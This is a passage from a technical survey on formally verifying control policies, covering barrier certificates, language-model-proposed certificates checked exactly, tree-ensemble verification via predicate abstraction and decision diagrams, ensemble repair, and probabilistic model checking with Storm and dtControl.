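If neither happens, it cuts the pieces more finely and tries again.

This loop always ends if the problem is *robust*. Let ε be a small positive number, and consider all plants whose rules differ from the model by at most ε in any state. The problem is robust if, for some such ε, one controller with one set of ranks works for all these plants, or if no controller works for any of them. The cart with its tree fixed is a borderline case that meets neither condition, whatever its position limit. If the rule were p′ = p + v + ε, the stopped cart would creep forwards and eventually pass the limit, however small ε was. In such cases the algorithm may still find a proof, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

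Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a vehicle that has to reach a goal without touching obstacles. Its state consists of two position coordinates, speed and heading, and they approximated its motion with 24 linear pieces. The table had 768 cells, each cut into four subcells. The solver had to find a control input for each cell and a rank for each of the 3,072 subcells, and decide which subcells belong to the invariant. The problem had roughly 7,000 constraints, which the solver CVC4 handled in 10 minutes. It found a controller for some obstacle layouts and proved that none of this form exists for others. The vehicle cannot turn on the spot or reverse, which makes some layouts impossible.

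A joint search can also cover requirements other than safety. *Control Closure Certificates* (Murali, Oumer and Zamani, 2025) searches for a controller that makes a system visit a region infinitely often, or only finitely often. Its certificate is a function of two states that must be non-negative whenever the system can get from the first to the second, so it describes which states can be reached from each state, not only which can be reached overall. The paper finds this function with sum-of-squares optimisation, which shows that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

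### Computed candidates and exact checks

Sum-of-squares tools and other numerical methods calculate in floating point, so the certificates they return may be slightly wrong. On the cart, where d must be exactly 7, a numerical solver might return 6.9999999 or 7.0000001, and both would fail the exact queries. Rounding to the nearest simple fraction gives 7 in either case. If the safety condition were p ≤ 7.5, any d from 7 to 7.5 would work and small errors would rarely matter.

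Larger certificates need a more careful repair. *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* (2026) demonstrates one on a problem from pure mathematics. A sum of squares corresponds to a matrix that is positive semidefinite (so that it never produces a negative value) and reproduces the polynomial's coefficients exactly. After a numerical solver found an approximate matrix, the researchers rounded its entries to fractions, calculated the resulting errors in the coefficients, and corrected the entries by solving linear equations exactly. They then used exact determinants to confirm that the corrected matrix was still positive semidefinite.

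Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, apply a similar idea to invariants of control systems. Their sets are zonotopes, which consist of all points c + Gλ with every entry of λ between −1 and 1. One zonotope lies inside another if there is a matrix of multipliers that satisfies certain equations and stays within a limit, much like the multipliers in Farkas' lemma. A fast numerical solver can look for the multipliers, but floating-point numbers satisfy the equations only approximately. They therefore prove a rule that tolerates a small error if the multipliers stay far enough below the limit, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X only has to check the multipliers. In the two case studies, a moving mass and a jet engine with two state variables each, they confirmed the final containment by looking at a plot instead of applying the rule, so those examples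 are not yet complete proofs.

A language model can also supply the candidate, because the check does not depend on where the candidate came from. In most of this work, the candidate is a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is at most 0 on the start states, is positive on the bad states, and never goes from at most 0 to positive during a run. The states with B ≤ 0 then form an invariant.

Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, use a language model to avoid the product of unknowns that made templates difficult. Their conditions contain the product of an unknown multiplier and the unknown function B. Once the model has generated a candidate B, only the multipliers remain to be found, which is a much easier convex problem. Similarly, in the cart example, once d = 7 is chosen, every constraint on μ and the λs is linear.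 To obtain training data, Ren and Zhao choose a random polynomial B and then construct a system for which it is a valid certificate. They report speed-ups of several orders of magnitude over traditional numerical methods. However, their final test is a numerical optimisation, so it would still need an exact check like the ones above.

Taheri and colleagues use a language model to propose the certificate. For 68 of their 100 test systems, it also proposes the controller. A quick test on 5,000 sampled states filters out poor proposals, and the SMT solvers Z3, cvc5 and Yices check the rest. Any violation goes back to the model, as in ICE. With Claude Sonnet 4, a single prompt solved 41 systems and the full loop solved 90. With ChatGPT-4o, they solved 17 and 46.

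Some of the systems are easy. In one two-dimensional example, every step brings the state a hundred times closer to the origin, so a circle around the origin is an obvious invariant. If a solver did not support a function such as sine, the tool could replace it with a polynomial approximation, and the proof then applies to the approximation.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) allows no such approximations. It checks each condition with an SMT solver or with the proof assistant Lean. For Lean, a language model writes the proof and a small trusted program checks every step. The tool verified 81 of 105 systems, 63 of them with the first proposal. The paper also rechecks certificates from five earlier tools, which had verified 19 systems by their own standards. Only 11 of the 19 passed the exact check. Four certificates from a sum-of-squares tool failed it, and for another four the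 solver's result could have been either a real violation or a near miss.

The 81 successful certificates required 296 checks, and SMT solvers settled 253 of them. When Cao and colleagues used SMT alone, it confirmed all 41 certificates for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the 40 for systems with functions such as cosine. A decision-tree controller with a piecewise linear plant is even easier to check with SMT. If the candidate set is defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, all three queries stay in linear arithmetic, where an SMT solver can always reach an exact answer given enough time.

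## Tree ensembles and predicate abstraction

A single tree often has to be large to control a system well. A *tree ensemble* divides the decision among several smaller trees. Each leaf holds one number per action instead of a single action. To choose an action, the controller finds the leaf that the current state reaches in each tree, adds up the numbers for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

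Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, give an example with three trees and two actions. For the state (4, 7, 2), the trees return

(6, 1) + (5, 8) + (1, 5) = (12, 14),

so the controller takes the second action. The first tree favours the first action by 5, but the other two favour the second action by 3 and 4.

Two training methods produce most ensembles. In *gradient boosting*, each new tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. In a *random forest*, each tree is trained on its own random sample of the data.

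### Why ensembles are harder to encode

A single tree with 16 leaves gives 16 cases, because the leaf determines the action. An ensemble's action depends on the combination of leaves, one from each tree, so twenty such trees give 16²⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. Most of these contain no states because their leaves have contradictory conditions, such as x ≤ 2 and x > 3, but many can remain. If the trees' 300 tests are spread evenly over six variables, the 50 thresholds per variable divide the state space into 51⁶ boxes, about 18 billion, and each box could have its own combination of leaves.

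*OC-space* (2026) measures difficulty by the size of the set of combinations that can occur. Many questions about ensembles can be answered by searching this set, which takes time linear or quadratic in its size. The general problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

The formula itself can still be short. Let zᵢₐ stand for the number that tree i returns for action a. Each leaf then becomes one implication, such as "if the state is in this leaf region, then zᵢ₁ = 6 and zᵢ₂ = 1", and the ensemble chooses action a when

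Σᵢ zᵢₐ ≥ Σᵢ zᵢ_b for every other action b.

Twenty trees need only 320 implications, but comparing the sums makes the search slow. When two tests in a single tree contradict each other, the solver learns a rule that removes many cases at once. With an ensemble, a contradiction may depend on one leaf from every tree, and the resulting rule then removes only that combination of leaves.

The ≥ sign allows every tied action, so it may add behaviour that the real controller doesn't have. A strict > would leave a tied state with no action, and the search would miss every run that passes through it.

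Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) show in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that, with three or more actions, naively comparing the chosen action with one rival at a time can give wrong results. Suppose action A beats B only where x ≤ 2 and beats C only where x > 3. A beats each rival in some states, but it never wins because no state satisfies both conditions.

### Grouping states by predicates

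A bounded check needs a fresh copy of the whole ensemble for every step. *Policy predicate abstraction* only ever asks about one step. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced it for neural networks, and Jain and colleagues extended it to tree ensembles in 2024. It works as follows:

1. Choose a list of conditions on the state, called *predicates*, such as p ≤ 7.
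2. Put all states that satisfy the same predicates into one group, called an *abstract state*.
3. For each pair of groups and each action, ask a solver whether some state in the first group makes the policy choose that action and can move to the second group.
4. Search the resulting graph from the groups that contain start states. If no path leads to a group with a bad state, the policy is safe.
5. If a path does lead there, check whether a real run follows it. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, the path is *spurious*, and the program adds predicates that exclude it and tries again.

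The cart from the earlier sections needs only one tree, but it shows how the refinement works. It starts at rest with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and must never pass 7. The table starts with the safety condition as the only predicate and adds one predicate per round. Each state is a pair (p, v).

| Predicates | Path to a bad state | Why it is spurious |
|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 7 | (7, 5) → (12, 0) | The cart starts at rest |
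| p ≤ 7, v ≤ 0 | (0, 0) → (0, 1), then (7, 5) → (12, 0) | The tree never commands velocity 5 |
| p ≤ 7, v ≤ 0, v ≤ 1 | (0, 0) → (0, 1), then (7, 1) → (8, 0) | After one step the cart is still at 1 or below |
| p ≤ 7, v ≤ 0, v ≤ 1, p ≤ 6 | none | – |

In the second row, the path jumps from (0, 1) to (7, 5) because both states satisfy p ≤ 7 and violate v ≤ 0. They belong to the same group, and the graph doesn't distinguish between states in a group. The new predicate v ≤ 1 separates them.

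With all four predicates, the search reaches three groups:

| Group | States | Possible next groups |
|---|---|---|
| A | p ≤ 6, v ≤ 0 | A, B |
| B | p ≤ 6, 0 < v ≤ 1 | A, B, C |
| C | 6 < p ≤ 7, v ≤ 0 | A, C |

Together, the reached groups contain exactly the states with p ≤ 7, v ≤ 1, and either p ≤ 6 or v ≤ 0. This is the inductive invariant that IC3 found for the cart. Whenever the search ends without reaching a bad state, the reached groups form an inductive invariant, because they contain all start states and the search has followed every step from their states. Jain and colleagues end each run when it reaches a goal state, so they don't count steps from goal states.

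The k predicates define up to 2ᵏ groups, but the search only has to build the ones it reaches. It also leaves out every transition that the plant allows but the policy never takes, whereas ordinary predicate abstraction includes them. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the refinement in step 5 for neural policies. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method from possible outcomes to their probabilities.

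### A solver that only understands boxes

Any solver that can handle the ensemble and the plant could answer the queries in step 3. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, which Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, introduced. Veritas searches a given box for the state that maximises

(sum for the chosen action) − (highest sum for any other action).

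If the maximum is positive, the policy chooses the action somewhere in the box. Veritas starts with the whole box and narrows it until it overlaps only one leaf of each tree, so all states in the remaining box have the same sums.

Veritas only accepts box constraints, which keep each variable between two constants. A plant rule such as p′ = p + v relates several variables, so it isn't a box constraint. Jain and colleagues turn such rules into additional trees. The next-state variables become extra inputs, which the original trees ignore, and the new trees give the chosen action a large penalty whenever the inputs violate the rule.

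Their example is the constraint y − x = 3 for whole numbers x and y. Suppose both range from 0 to 5. Of the 36 pairs, only (0, 3), (1, 4) and (2, 5) satisfy the constraint. Each of the other 33 gets its own tree, which returns the penalty δ for that pair and 0 for all others. The tree for x = 1, y = 3 is:

```
x < 1 ?
├─ yes:  0
└─ no:   x < 2 ?
         ├─ no:   0
         └─ yes:  y < 3 ?
                  ├─ yes:  0
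                  └─ no:   y < 4 ?
                           ├─ yes:  δ
                           └─ no:   0
```

The penalty δ is the lowest sum the original ensemble could give any action, minus the highest. If all sums lie between −10 and 15, δ = −25. Suppose the chosen action scores 14 at (1, 3) and its rival scores 12. The penalty lowers 14 to −11, so the rival wins. Even the best possible score would drop to 15 − 25 = −10, and no rival can score lower. At (1, 4), all 33 trees return 0, so the comparison is unchanged. Veritas therefore finds a state where the chosen action wins exactly when one exists that satisfies the constraint.

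The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint. For p′ = p + v with 100 values per variable, there would be close to a million trees. Jain and colleagues consider this growth acceptable because most constraints in their queries involve few variables.

Real-valued variables have infinitely many violating values, so the trees cannot list them. But the ensemble's thresholds divide the state space into boxes within which its sums do not change, and it is enough to penalise the boxes that contain no solution. For example, suppose the constraint is y − x = 1 and the ensemble has one threshold for each variable, x < 1.3 and y < 2.4. The box with x < 1.3 and y ≥ 2.4 gets a penalty because the constraint would require y < 2.3 there. The other three boxes all contain solutions. Veritas may return a state such as (0, 0), which violates the constraint, but the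 yes-or-no answer is still correct because the same box contains (0, 1), which satisfies the constraint and gets the same action.

This construction is exact for one constraint but not always for several, because it tests each one separately. In the cart example, no values satisfy p′ = p + v, p + v ≤ 7 and p′ > 7 together. But a large box can contain a solution to each constraint, so it gets no penalty and Veritas may report a transition that doesn't exist. The paper's theorem that the construction stays exact for any number of constraints is therefore wrong as printed. The error can only add transitions, so a "safe" result is still a proof, but it can cause false alarms that further predicates may not remove. Whole-number variables don't have this problem, because the trees penalise every violating combination of their values individually.

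### Alternatives and impossible actions

Queries also contain "or", for example when an action is possible under several conditions. Running a separate query for each combination of alternatives would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries for just ten conditions with three alternatives each.

Jain and colleagues instead add a switch for each constraint, a new input that Veritas can set to 0 or 1. Each constraint's penalty trees also test its switch and apply only when it is 0. For "φ₁ or φ₂", another tree returns 0 if at least one switch is 0, and δ otherwise. To avoid all penalties, Veritas must set at least one switch to 0 and satisfy the corresponding constraint.

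The same trees can exclude impossible actions. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, a gripper can't pick up a block that has another one on top. With an *applicability filter*, the policy takes the highest-scoring action that is possible in the current state. The encoding penalizes every impossible action.

However, penalties can cancel out. Suppose the chosen action scores 14 but violates a plant rule, and its only alternative scores 12 but is impossible. After the penalties they score −11 and −13, so the chosen action wrongly wins. Jain and colleagues therefore add a dummy action that does nothing and always scores −10, the lowest sum in the original ensemble. It outscores every penalised action, so Veritas correctly finds no transition.

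### Experiments with Veritas

Jain and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of system:

- **Blocksworld**, in versions that show the policy the cost of each action or hide it.
- **Transport**, in which a truck delivers packages. One version also tells the policy how many packages are to the left of the truck.
- **Beluga**, a model of parts logistics at Airbus. Parts arrive by cargo plane in one order and the factory requests them in another, so some have to wait in racks. A state is unsafe when every rack is occupied.
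- **Turtlebot**, a small wheeled robot that measures its distance to obstacles and can turn left, turn right or drive forward.

The first three use integer variables, while Turtlebot uses real ones. The robot's sensor readings change nonlinearly as it moves, so the model allows a range of outcomes that includes the true one. Earlier work had checked only whether the robot would drive forward when it was directly in front of a wall. Jain and colleagues started it K steps from the nearest obstacle and checked whether it would ever hit one.

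The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees, with depths from 4 to 15, and were trained to imitate neural networks. For the whole-number systems, ensembles that had failed in simulation were discarded, and those with the highest reward were kept. Each verification run was limited to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

The method took at least ten times as long with Z3 or the mixed-integer solver Gurobi as with Veritas, except on the smallest Blocksworld problems, where Gurobi was competitive. Because only the solver changed, this is strong evidence for specialised solvers such as Veritas.

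With one exception, the ensembles also took less time to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. Some proofs finished within seconds when the proof for the corresponding network hit the 12-hour limit. The networks needed a different solver, though, which may explain part of the difference. Outside Beluga, the ensembles chose the same action as the network in nearly every state and reached the goal about as often. Scherer Putrich, Nico Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, replaced the neurons with logical formulas and also found policies that were often competitive with ordinary networks and much faster to verify.

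On Turtlebot, one of the networks was unsafe but the ensembles trained to imitate it were safe. In the last step before the wall, the ensembles turned where the network drove forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, because nothing in the training rewarded it. For ensembles that imitated a safe network, the verification time didn't grow with the distance K, because the method found the same simple reason for safety each time.

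The results were mixed against nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker that can run many of the methods from earlier sections on an encoded ensemble:

| System | Result for the ensembles |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Predicate abstraction with Veritas was faster |
| Transport | Predicate abstraction with Veritas was mostly faster |
| Transport with the extra input, Beluga | About equal without the applicability filter; some nuXmv methods were faster with it |
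| Turtlebot | Every nuXmv method ran out of time or memory |

The nuXmv methods included bounded checks, IC3, and a form of predicate abstraction that uses k-induction. The tool's ordinary predicate abstraction, which is the most similar to the new method, ran out of memory on every problem. No nuXmv method was best throughout, whereas Veritas without the filter performed consistently.

A "safe" result here means only that no run reaches a bad state before reaching the goal. Jain and colleagues measured in simulation how often the policies reach the goal, but didn't prove that the policies reach it.

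### Repairing an ensemble

An ensemble that fails verification is easy to change locally, because each state uses only one leaf per tree. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues use this in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (2026), in a loop that tests a policy, repairs it and tries to verify it. They look for *faults*, which are decisions that can take the system from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none can. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest change in the leaf values that makes the policy choose a different action in all the faulty states.

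Other states share those leaves, so the repair can also remove faults that testing never found. In a Beluga problem with five jigs (the frames that carry aircraft parts), the original policy was unsafe from every start state. After the loop fixed 2,574 faults and added 19 trees to the original 20, a version of IC3 for ensembles proved the repaired policy safe. Cascioli and colleagues also tried penalty trees, which change the decision only in the exact states listed as faults. With the same list, the policy was still unsafe from every start state.

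Across the 21 problems with listed results, six of the repaired policies have a safety proof. Three of the proofs came from predicate abstraction and three from IC3. On 12 more problems, the repair reduced the share of unsafe start states, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. These 12 include all three problems with real-valued variables.

Verification also improved one of the repairs. On a delivery problem with icy roads, a repair loop that relied on testing alone left the policy unsafe from 29.3% of the sampled start states. The full loop used the failing run that the verifier found to locate further faults, and predicate abstraction proved the final policy safe.

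Making a policy safe sometimes made it less useful. On one Blocksworld problem with eight blocks, the repaired policy is proven safe but reaches the goal in only 77.7% of test runs, down from 92%, because it sometimes cycles through the same states.

### Searching with decision diagrams

Predicate abstraction groups states that may behave differently, so it produces spurious paths. Schubert and Höller avoid them by computing the exact set of reachable states. They store this set as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD), which tests the bits of each variable in a fixed order to determine whether a state is in the set.

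Suppose p is a whole number from 0 to 7, written with three bits worth 4, 2 and 1. The set p ≤ 5 contains every value except 6 and 7, so its diagram is:

```
bit worth 4 ?
├─ 0:  in
└─ 1:  bit worth 2 ?
       ├─ 0:  in
       └─ 1:  out
```

The last bit makes no difference, so the diagram leaves it out. In larger diagrams, identical parts also merge, and a small diagram can represent an enormous number of states. For a fixed order of bits, each set has exactly one reduced diagram, which makes it easy to check whether two sets are equal.

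Schubert and Höller first compute a diagram for each action's *policy region*, the set of states in which the ensemble chooses that action. The search starts with the set of all start states and repeats four steps:

1. If the set contains a bad state, report that the policy is unsafe.
2. Remove the goal states.
3. Split the remaining states by policy region, and apply each action to its own part.
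4. Collect all the successors. If they add nothing new, report that the policy is safe.

The printed pseudocode keeps only the latest successors and stops when two consecutive sets are equal, so it would never stop on a policy that alternates between two states. Keeping all the states reached so far fixes this and makes the final set an inductive invariant, again apart from steps out of goal states.

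The difficult part is computing the policy regions. One method goes through the trees together, splitting the state space into smaller boxes until the winning action is certain. This can happen well before the method has reached a leaf in every tree. In one of Schubert and Höller's examples, the first action leads 10 to −3 with two trees left. The second action can gain at most 7 on the first in any leaf of one tree and at most 5 in any leaf of the other. The total of 12 is less than the lead of 13, so neither tree needs to be searched further.

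A simpler test compares the lowest possible total for the first action with the highest possible total for the second. Here these are 10 and 12, so the test is inconclusive. It combines the worst leaf for the first action with the best leaf for the second as if both could occur together, even when they are different leaves.

The other method converts each tree into a diagram whose ends hold lists of scores, adds the diagrams, and replaces each list of sums with the winning action. Schubert and Höller found that computing the regions for the entire state space usually took far longer than the search itself. Their *incremental* version therefore repeats the computation at every step, but only for the states the search has just reached.

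They ran all versions on the whole-number problems of Jain and colleagues, without the applicability filter and with the same limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The table shows some of the harder cases, with times in seconds. The column for boxes gives the fastest of six variants, and a dash means the method ran out of time or memory.

| Policy | Trees, maximum depth | Incremental diagrams | Regions from boxes | Predicate abstraction with Veritas |
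|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 6, boosted, costs shown | 20, 8 | 138 | – | 3,153 |
| Blocksworld 6, forest, costs shown | 10, 10 | 12 | 430 | 2,118 |
| Blocksworld 8, boosted, costs hidden | 30, 8 | 1,459 | – | 12,140 |
| Blocksworld 8, forest, costs hidden | 30, 15 | – | 4,339 | – |
| Transport, boosted | 10, 4 | 2 | 3 | 1,075 |
| Transport, forest | 20, 15 | – | 3,472 | – |

Of the 30 policies, the incremental version settled 27 and predicate abstraction settled 26, so the main difference is speed. On the smallest Blocksworld problems, both needed only a few seconds. Neither could settle two of the three forests with a maximum depth of 15, but the box-based method verified one in 58 minutes and the other in 72. Across all methods, 28 policies were found to be safe and one, the boosted Transport policy, unsafe. For the remaining policy, the search was in effect a bounded check, ruling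 out only failing runs of 28 steps or fewer.

The Beluga results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. For five of the six policies, the search ended after a single step, so these policies never led to a state outside the set of start states. A likely reason is the missing applicability filter. Without it, a run ends when the policy's highest-scoring action is impossible, and the search counts this as safe.

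Schubert and Höller's method requires every variable to be a bounded integer, because a diagram needs a finite number of bits. It therefore cannot handle Turtlebot or cart-pole as modelled here. One could round positions and velocities to a grid, but the search would then cover a different system. Its result would apply to the original system only if each rounded step included every state the real step could reach. This over-approximation would make false alarms possible again.

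## Random transitions and probability bounds

So far, a random event such as a missed motor command has only been one more outcome the solver can choose. When the plant is random, "safe" can mean two things. *Worst-case safety* requires that no possible outcome, however unlikely, leads to a bad state. The ordinary formula already checks this, because it joins the possible outcomes with "or" and leaves out their probabilities. *Probabilistic safety* allows bad states but requires the probability of reaching one to stay below a chosen limit.

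### A cart with unreliable brakes

Suppose the cart ignores each braking command with probability 0.1 and keeps its old velocity. Its right-hand mode becomes

p > 5 ∧ p′ = p + v ∧ (v′ = 0 ∨ v′ = v),

and the safety condition is still p ≤ 7. A bounded check with horizon 8 now finds a failing run. A cart that starts at 0.5 reaches 5.5, ignores the brake, moves on to 6.5 at velocity 1 and then reaches 7.5. The controller is therefore not worst-case safe.

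The probability of passing 7 is exactly 0.1 from every start. Let q be the position where the tree first commands a stop. The cart arrives there at velocity 1 from a position of at most 5, so 5 < q ≤ 6. Whether or not the command succeeds, the cart next moves to q + 1, which is at most 7.

- With probability 0.9 the brake works, and the cart stays at q + 1 forever. It may ignore later braking commands, but then it only keeps its velocity of 0.
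- With probability 0.1 the cart still has velocity 1, so its next position is q + 2, which is above 7. The second braking command comes too late to prevent this.

If we move the limit to 8, the cart passes it only if it ignores two commands in a row, which has probability 0.01. With a limit of 9, the probability is 0.001. The worst-case check fails for every limit because it includes runs in which the cart ignores every command.

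The smaller probabilities depend on the failures being independent, whereas a worst-case proof does not. If a brake that fails once stays broken, the cart passes any limit from 7 upwards with probability 0.1. Longer runs also raise the probability. A cart that made ten separate trips with the same brakes would pass 7 on at least one trip with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Checking a given tree

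In a Markov decision process (MDP) with finitely many states, a fixed tree allows only one action in each state. The result is a *Markov chain*, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) defines as an MDP with a single choice in each state. The probabilistic model checker Storm can compute the probability that such a chain ever reaches a bad state.

The cart that starts at 0 visits only whole-number positions, so we can do this by hand. Let x(p, v) be the probability of passing 7 from the state (p, v). At rest at 7 it is 0, and at 7 with velocity 1 it is 1. For every other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

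x(6, 1) = 0.9 · x(7, 0) + 0.1 · x(7, 1) = 0.1.

Each earlier state has only one successor, so x(5, 1) = x(6, 1), and so on back to x(0, 0) = 0.1. When a chain contains loops, as most do, Storm has to solve the equations for all states together.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC connects a learned policy to Storm. COOL-MC begins at the start state and queries the policy only in states that the policy can reach, so the chain is often much smaller than the full MDP. The paper's example query is whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is less than 0.1. The cart would narrowly fail this test because its probability is exactly 0.1. In practice, the answer for such a borderline case may be unreliable. Heck and colleagues, for example, ran Storm with a numerical precision of 10⁻⁴, whereas an SMT solver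 calculates with exact fractions.

Checking a given tree on a finite model therefore doesn't require an SMT solver. Finding a small tree that meets a probability bound is harder. Storm can quickly compute the best policy when each state can have its own action, but each leaf of a tree assigns one action to many states.

### Searching for a tree

Heck and colleagues use Z3 to search for the tree and Storm to evaluate it. They call this *satisfiability modulo probabilistic model checking*. The user sets the number of nodes N, including the leaves, and a value that the tree has to achieve, such as a 99% chance of reaching the goal without failing. Each node i has five variables:

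| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| leafᵢ | Whether the node is a leaf |
| prop_indexᵢ | Which state variable the node tests |
| constᵢ | The threshold of the test, or the action if the node is a leaf |
| leftᵢ, rightᵢ | The node's two children |

Further constraints require the tree to have (N + 1)/2 leaves and every node except the root to have exactly one parent. They also link the variables to the action the tree takes in each state.

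Z3 fixes the choices one at a time. As it does so, Storm computes the best value that any policy could still achieve in the MDP with all undecided choices left open. If this value is too low, no completion of the tree can work, so Z3 backtracks. Storm does the job that the simplex procedure does in linear arithmetic.

A high value doesn't guarantee that a suitable tree exists, because when choices are left open, the best policy may take different actions in two states that end up in the same leaf. Once Z3 has fixed every choice, only a Markov chain remains, and Storm computes the value of that tree.

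Storm also reports which choices caused the failure. In one example, a beetle on a small grid has to reach a corner and must always move in the same direction on tiles of the same colour. Z3 tries north on yellow, south on red and west on blue, and leaves green unassigned. Storm finds that no direction on green gets the beetle to the corner, and that the beetle never reaches a red tile, so the choice for red is irrelevant. Z3 can therefore exclude north on yellow together with west on blue, which rules out all 16 combinations of directions for red and green.

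The method can also look for a *robust* tree, which must achieve the required value in each of several environments but has no input identifying the environment. Z3 proposes a tree, then searches for an environment in which it falls short. If Z3 finds one, it rules out that tree and proposes another; otherwise, the tree is robust. Each environment stays fixed throughout a run, whereas the wind in the earlier cart example could change at every step.

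Heck and colleagues tested the robust version on 14 models with eight tree sizes each, from 1 to 15 nodes, and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. It settled 77 of the 112 problems, either by finding a tree or by proving that no tree of that size works. Z3 settled only 24 when given each whole problem as one formula in linear arithmetic. The robust version also settled all 24, about 20 times faster on average.

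The table shows some of the results, with times in seconds. A dash means that the single formula ran out of time or memory.

| Model | Largest size ruled out | Smallest tree found | Time for the same tree with a single formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuel-04 | 5 nodes (1) | 7 nodes (2) | 213 |
| pacman-6 | 1 node (6) | 3 nodes (13) | – |
| rocks-6-4 | 3 nodes (16) | 5 nodes (249) | – |
| avoid-8-2 | 1 node (10) | 3 nodes (1,191) | – |
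| obstacles-2-3, with memory | 13 nodes (11) | 15 nodes (5) | – |
| catch-5 | 7 nodes (749) | none within the limit | – |

A binary tree has an odd number of nodes, so each tree in the table is provably the smallest that works for its model.

In rocks-6-4, an agent has to collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are. An earlier search algorithm could not find a policy that works for every arrangement, although its developers knew that one existed. The agent slips to the left of its direction of travel with probability 10%, and the five-node tree succeeds by steering it so that these slips carry it along a spiral through every cell. This is a solution only in the probabilistic sense, because in a worst-case analysis the agent might never slip, and then it would not follow the spiral.

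*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for trees of minimal depth instead of minimal size. The method rules out whole groups of policies at once and uses an SMT solver to test whether a candidate policy fits into a tree. It can also shrink an existing tree. On an MDP with 1.5 million states, it made a given tree 90% smaller while losing 1% of the optimal performance.

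### Compiling a tree from a proved strategy

One can also start with a strategy that another tool has already proved safe and compress its table into a tree, for instance with dtControl. A tree that reproduces the table exactly keeps its safety guarantee and any probability bound proved for it.

Exact trees can be very large. Kinská and colleagues report that dtControl 2 produced a tree with 171,373 nodes for a protocol that stops five processes from using a shared resource at the same time.

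The tree can be smaller if the table lists several acceptable actions for each state. For safety alone, the tree may choose any action that preserves the best achievable probability of staying safe. This rule isn't enough when the system also has to reach a goal. Kinská and colleagues give an example with two neighbouring states, each with its own exit to the goal. Moving to the neighbour first is harmless because the goal is still reachable from there, but a tree that does this in both states sends the system back and forth forever. Their tool avoids the problem by listing only actions that also have some chance of bringing the system closer to the goal.

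The July 2026 version, dtControl 2+ε, accepts a small loss ε in return for a smaller tree. It first drops each state where the best and worst probabilities of success that any policy could achieve differ by less than ε. The tree can do anything in such a state and afterwards without losing more than ε. The tool then tries to replace individual tests with single leaves, and Storm computes the value of each new tree. If a finished tree loses more than ε, the tool undoes some of the simplifications and tries again.

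If the original strategy never fails, an exact tree never fails either, but a tree built with ε = 0.01 may fail with a probability of up to 1%, so it may no longer be worst-case safe. If even the best strategy fails 5% of the time, the tree may fail up to 6% of the time. The bound also applies only to runs from the model's start state. If someone moves the robot to a state that the tool has dropped, there is no guarantee about what happens next.

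Kinská and colleagues tested the tool on 38 models, most of them with between 40,000 and 500,000 states. They consider a tree of at most 15 nodes small enough to explain:

| Allowed loss ε | Models with a tree of at most 15 nodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 |

A loss of one in a million therefore gives nearly all of the benefit, and is much easier to accept in a safety-critical system than a loss of one in a hundred. With ε = 0.01, 18 of the trees were a single leaf. Such a tree takes one fixed action whenever that action is available and otherwise picks an available action at random. The tree with 171,373 nodes also shrank to a single node, because in that model the process can reach its target with certainty from every reachable state.

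The search tool by Andriushchenko and colleagues solved only 15 of the 38 models within 20 minutes, and in nine cases its trees were larger than those from dtControl 2+ε. Compilation thus works better on large models, but it doesn't prove that its trees are the smallest possible.

### Continuous states

Storm needs a finite model, but the cart can start anywhere between 0 and 1. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bound the probability of failure for systems with continuous states. For a single state s, the probability Fₖ(s) of failing within k steps is

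- 1 if s is a bad state,
- 0 if s is not bad and k = 0,
- otherwise the sum of P(s, s′) · Fₖ₋₁(s′) over all possible next states s′, where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′.

No program can compute the probability separately for each of infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker group the states, much as predicate abstraction does, and assume the worst case within each group. This gives an upper bound on the true probability.

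The choice of groups affects how tight the bound is. Suppose one group contains all cart states with 5 < p ≤ 7 and v = 1. A cart at 7 with velocity 1 is certain to fail, so the bound for the whole group is 1. If we split the group at 6, the states with 5 < p ≤ 6 get a bound of 0.1. Every run passes through this smaller group before it can fail, so the bound for all start positions is also 0.1, which is exact. Bacci and Parker's method also splits groups when the bounds are too loose.

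Their policies are neural networks that choose actions at random, with probabilities that vary from state to state, so each transition between groups has a range of probabilities. A decision tree with one action per leaf is easier to handle. If a group lies inside a single leaf region, the tree takes the same action throughout, and only the plant is random. If the plant's probabilities are also fixed, as with the cart's brakes, an ordinary MDP is enough. Bacci and Parker used such a model in earlier work on actions that sometimes fail.

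### Invariants over distributions

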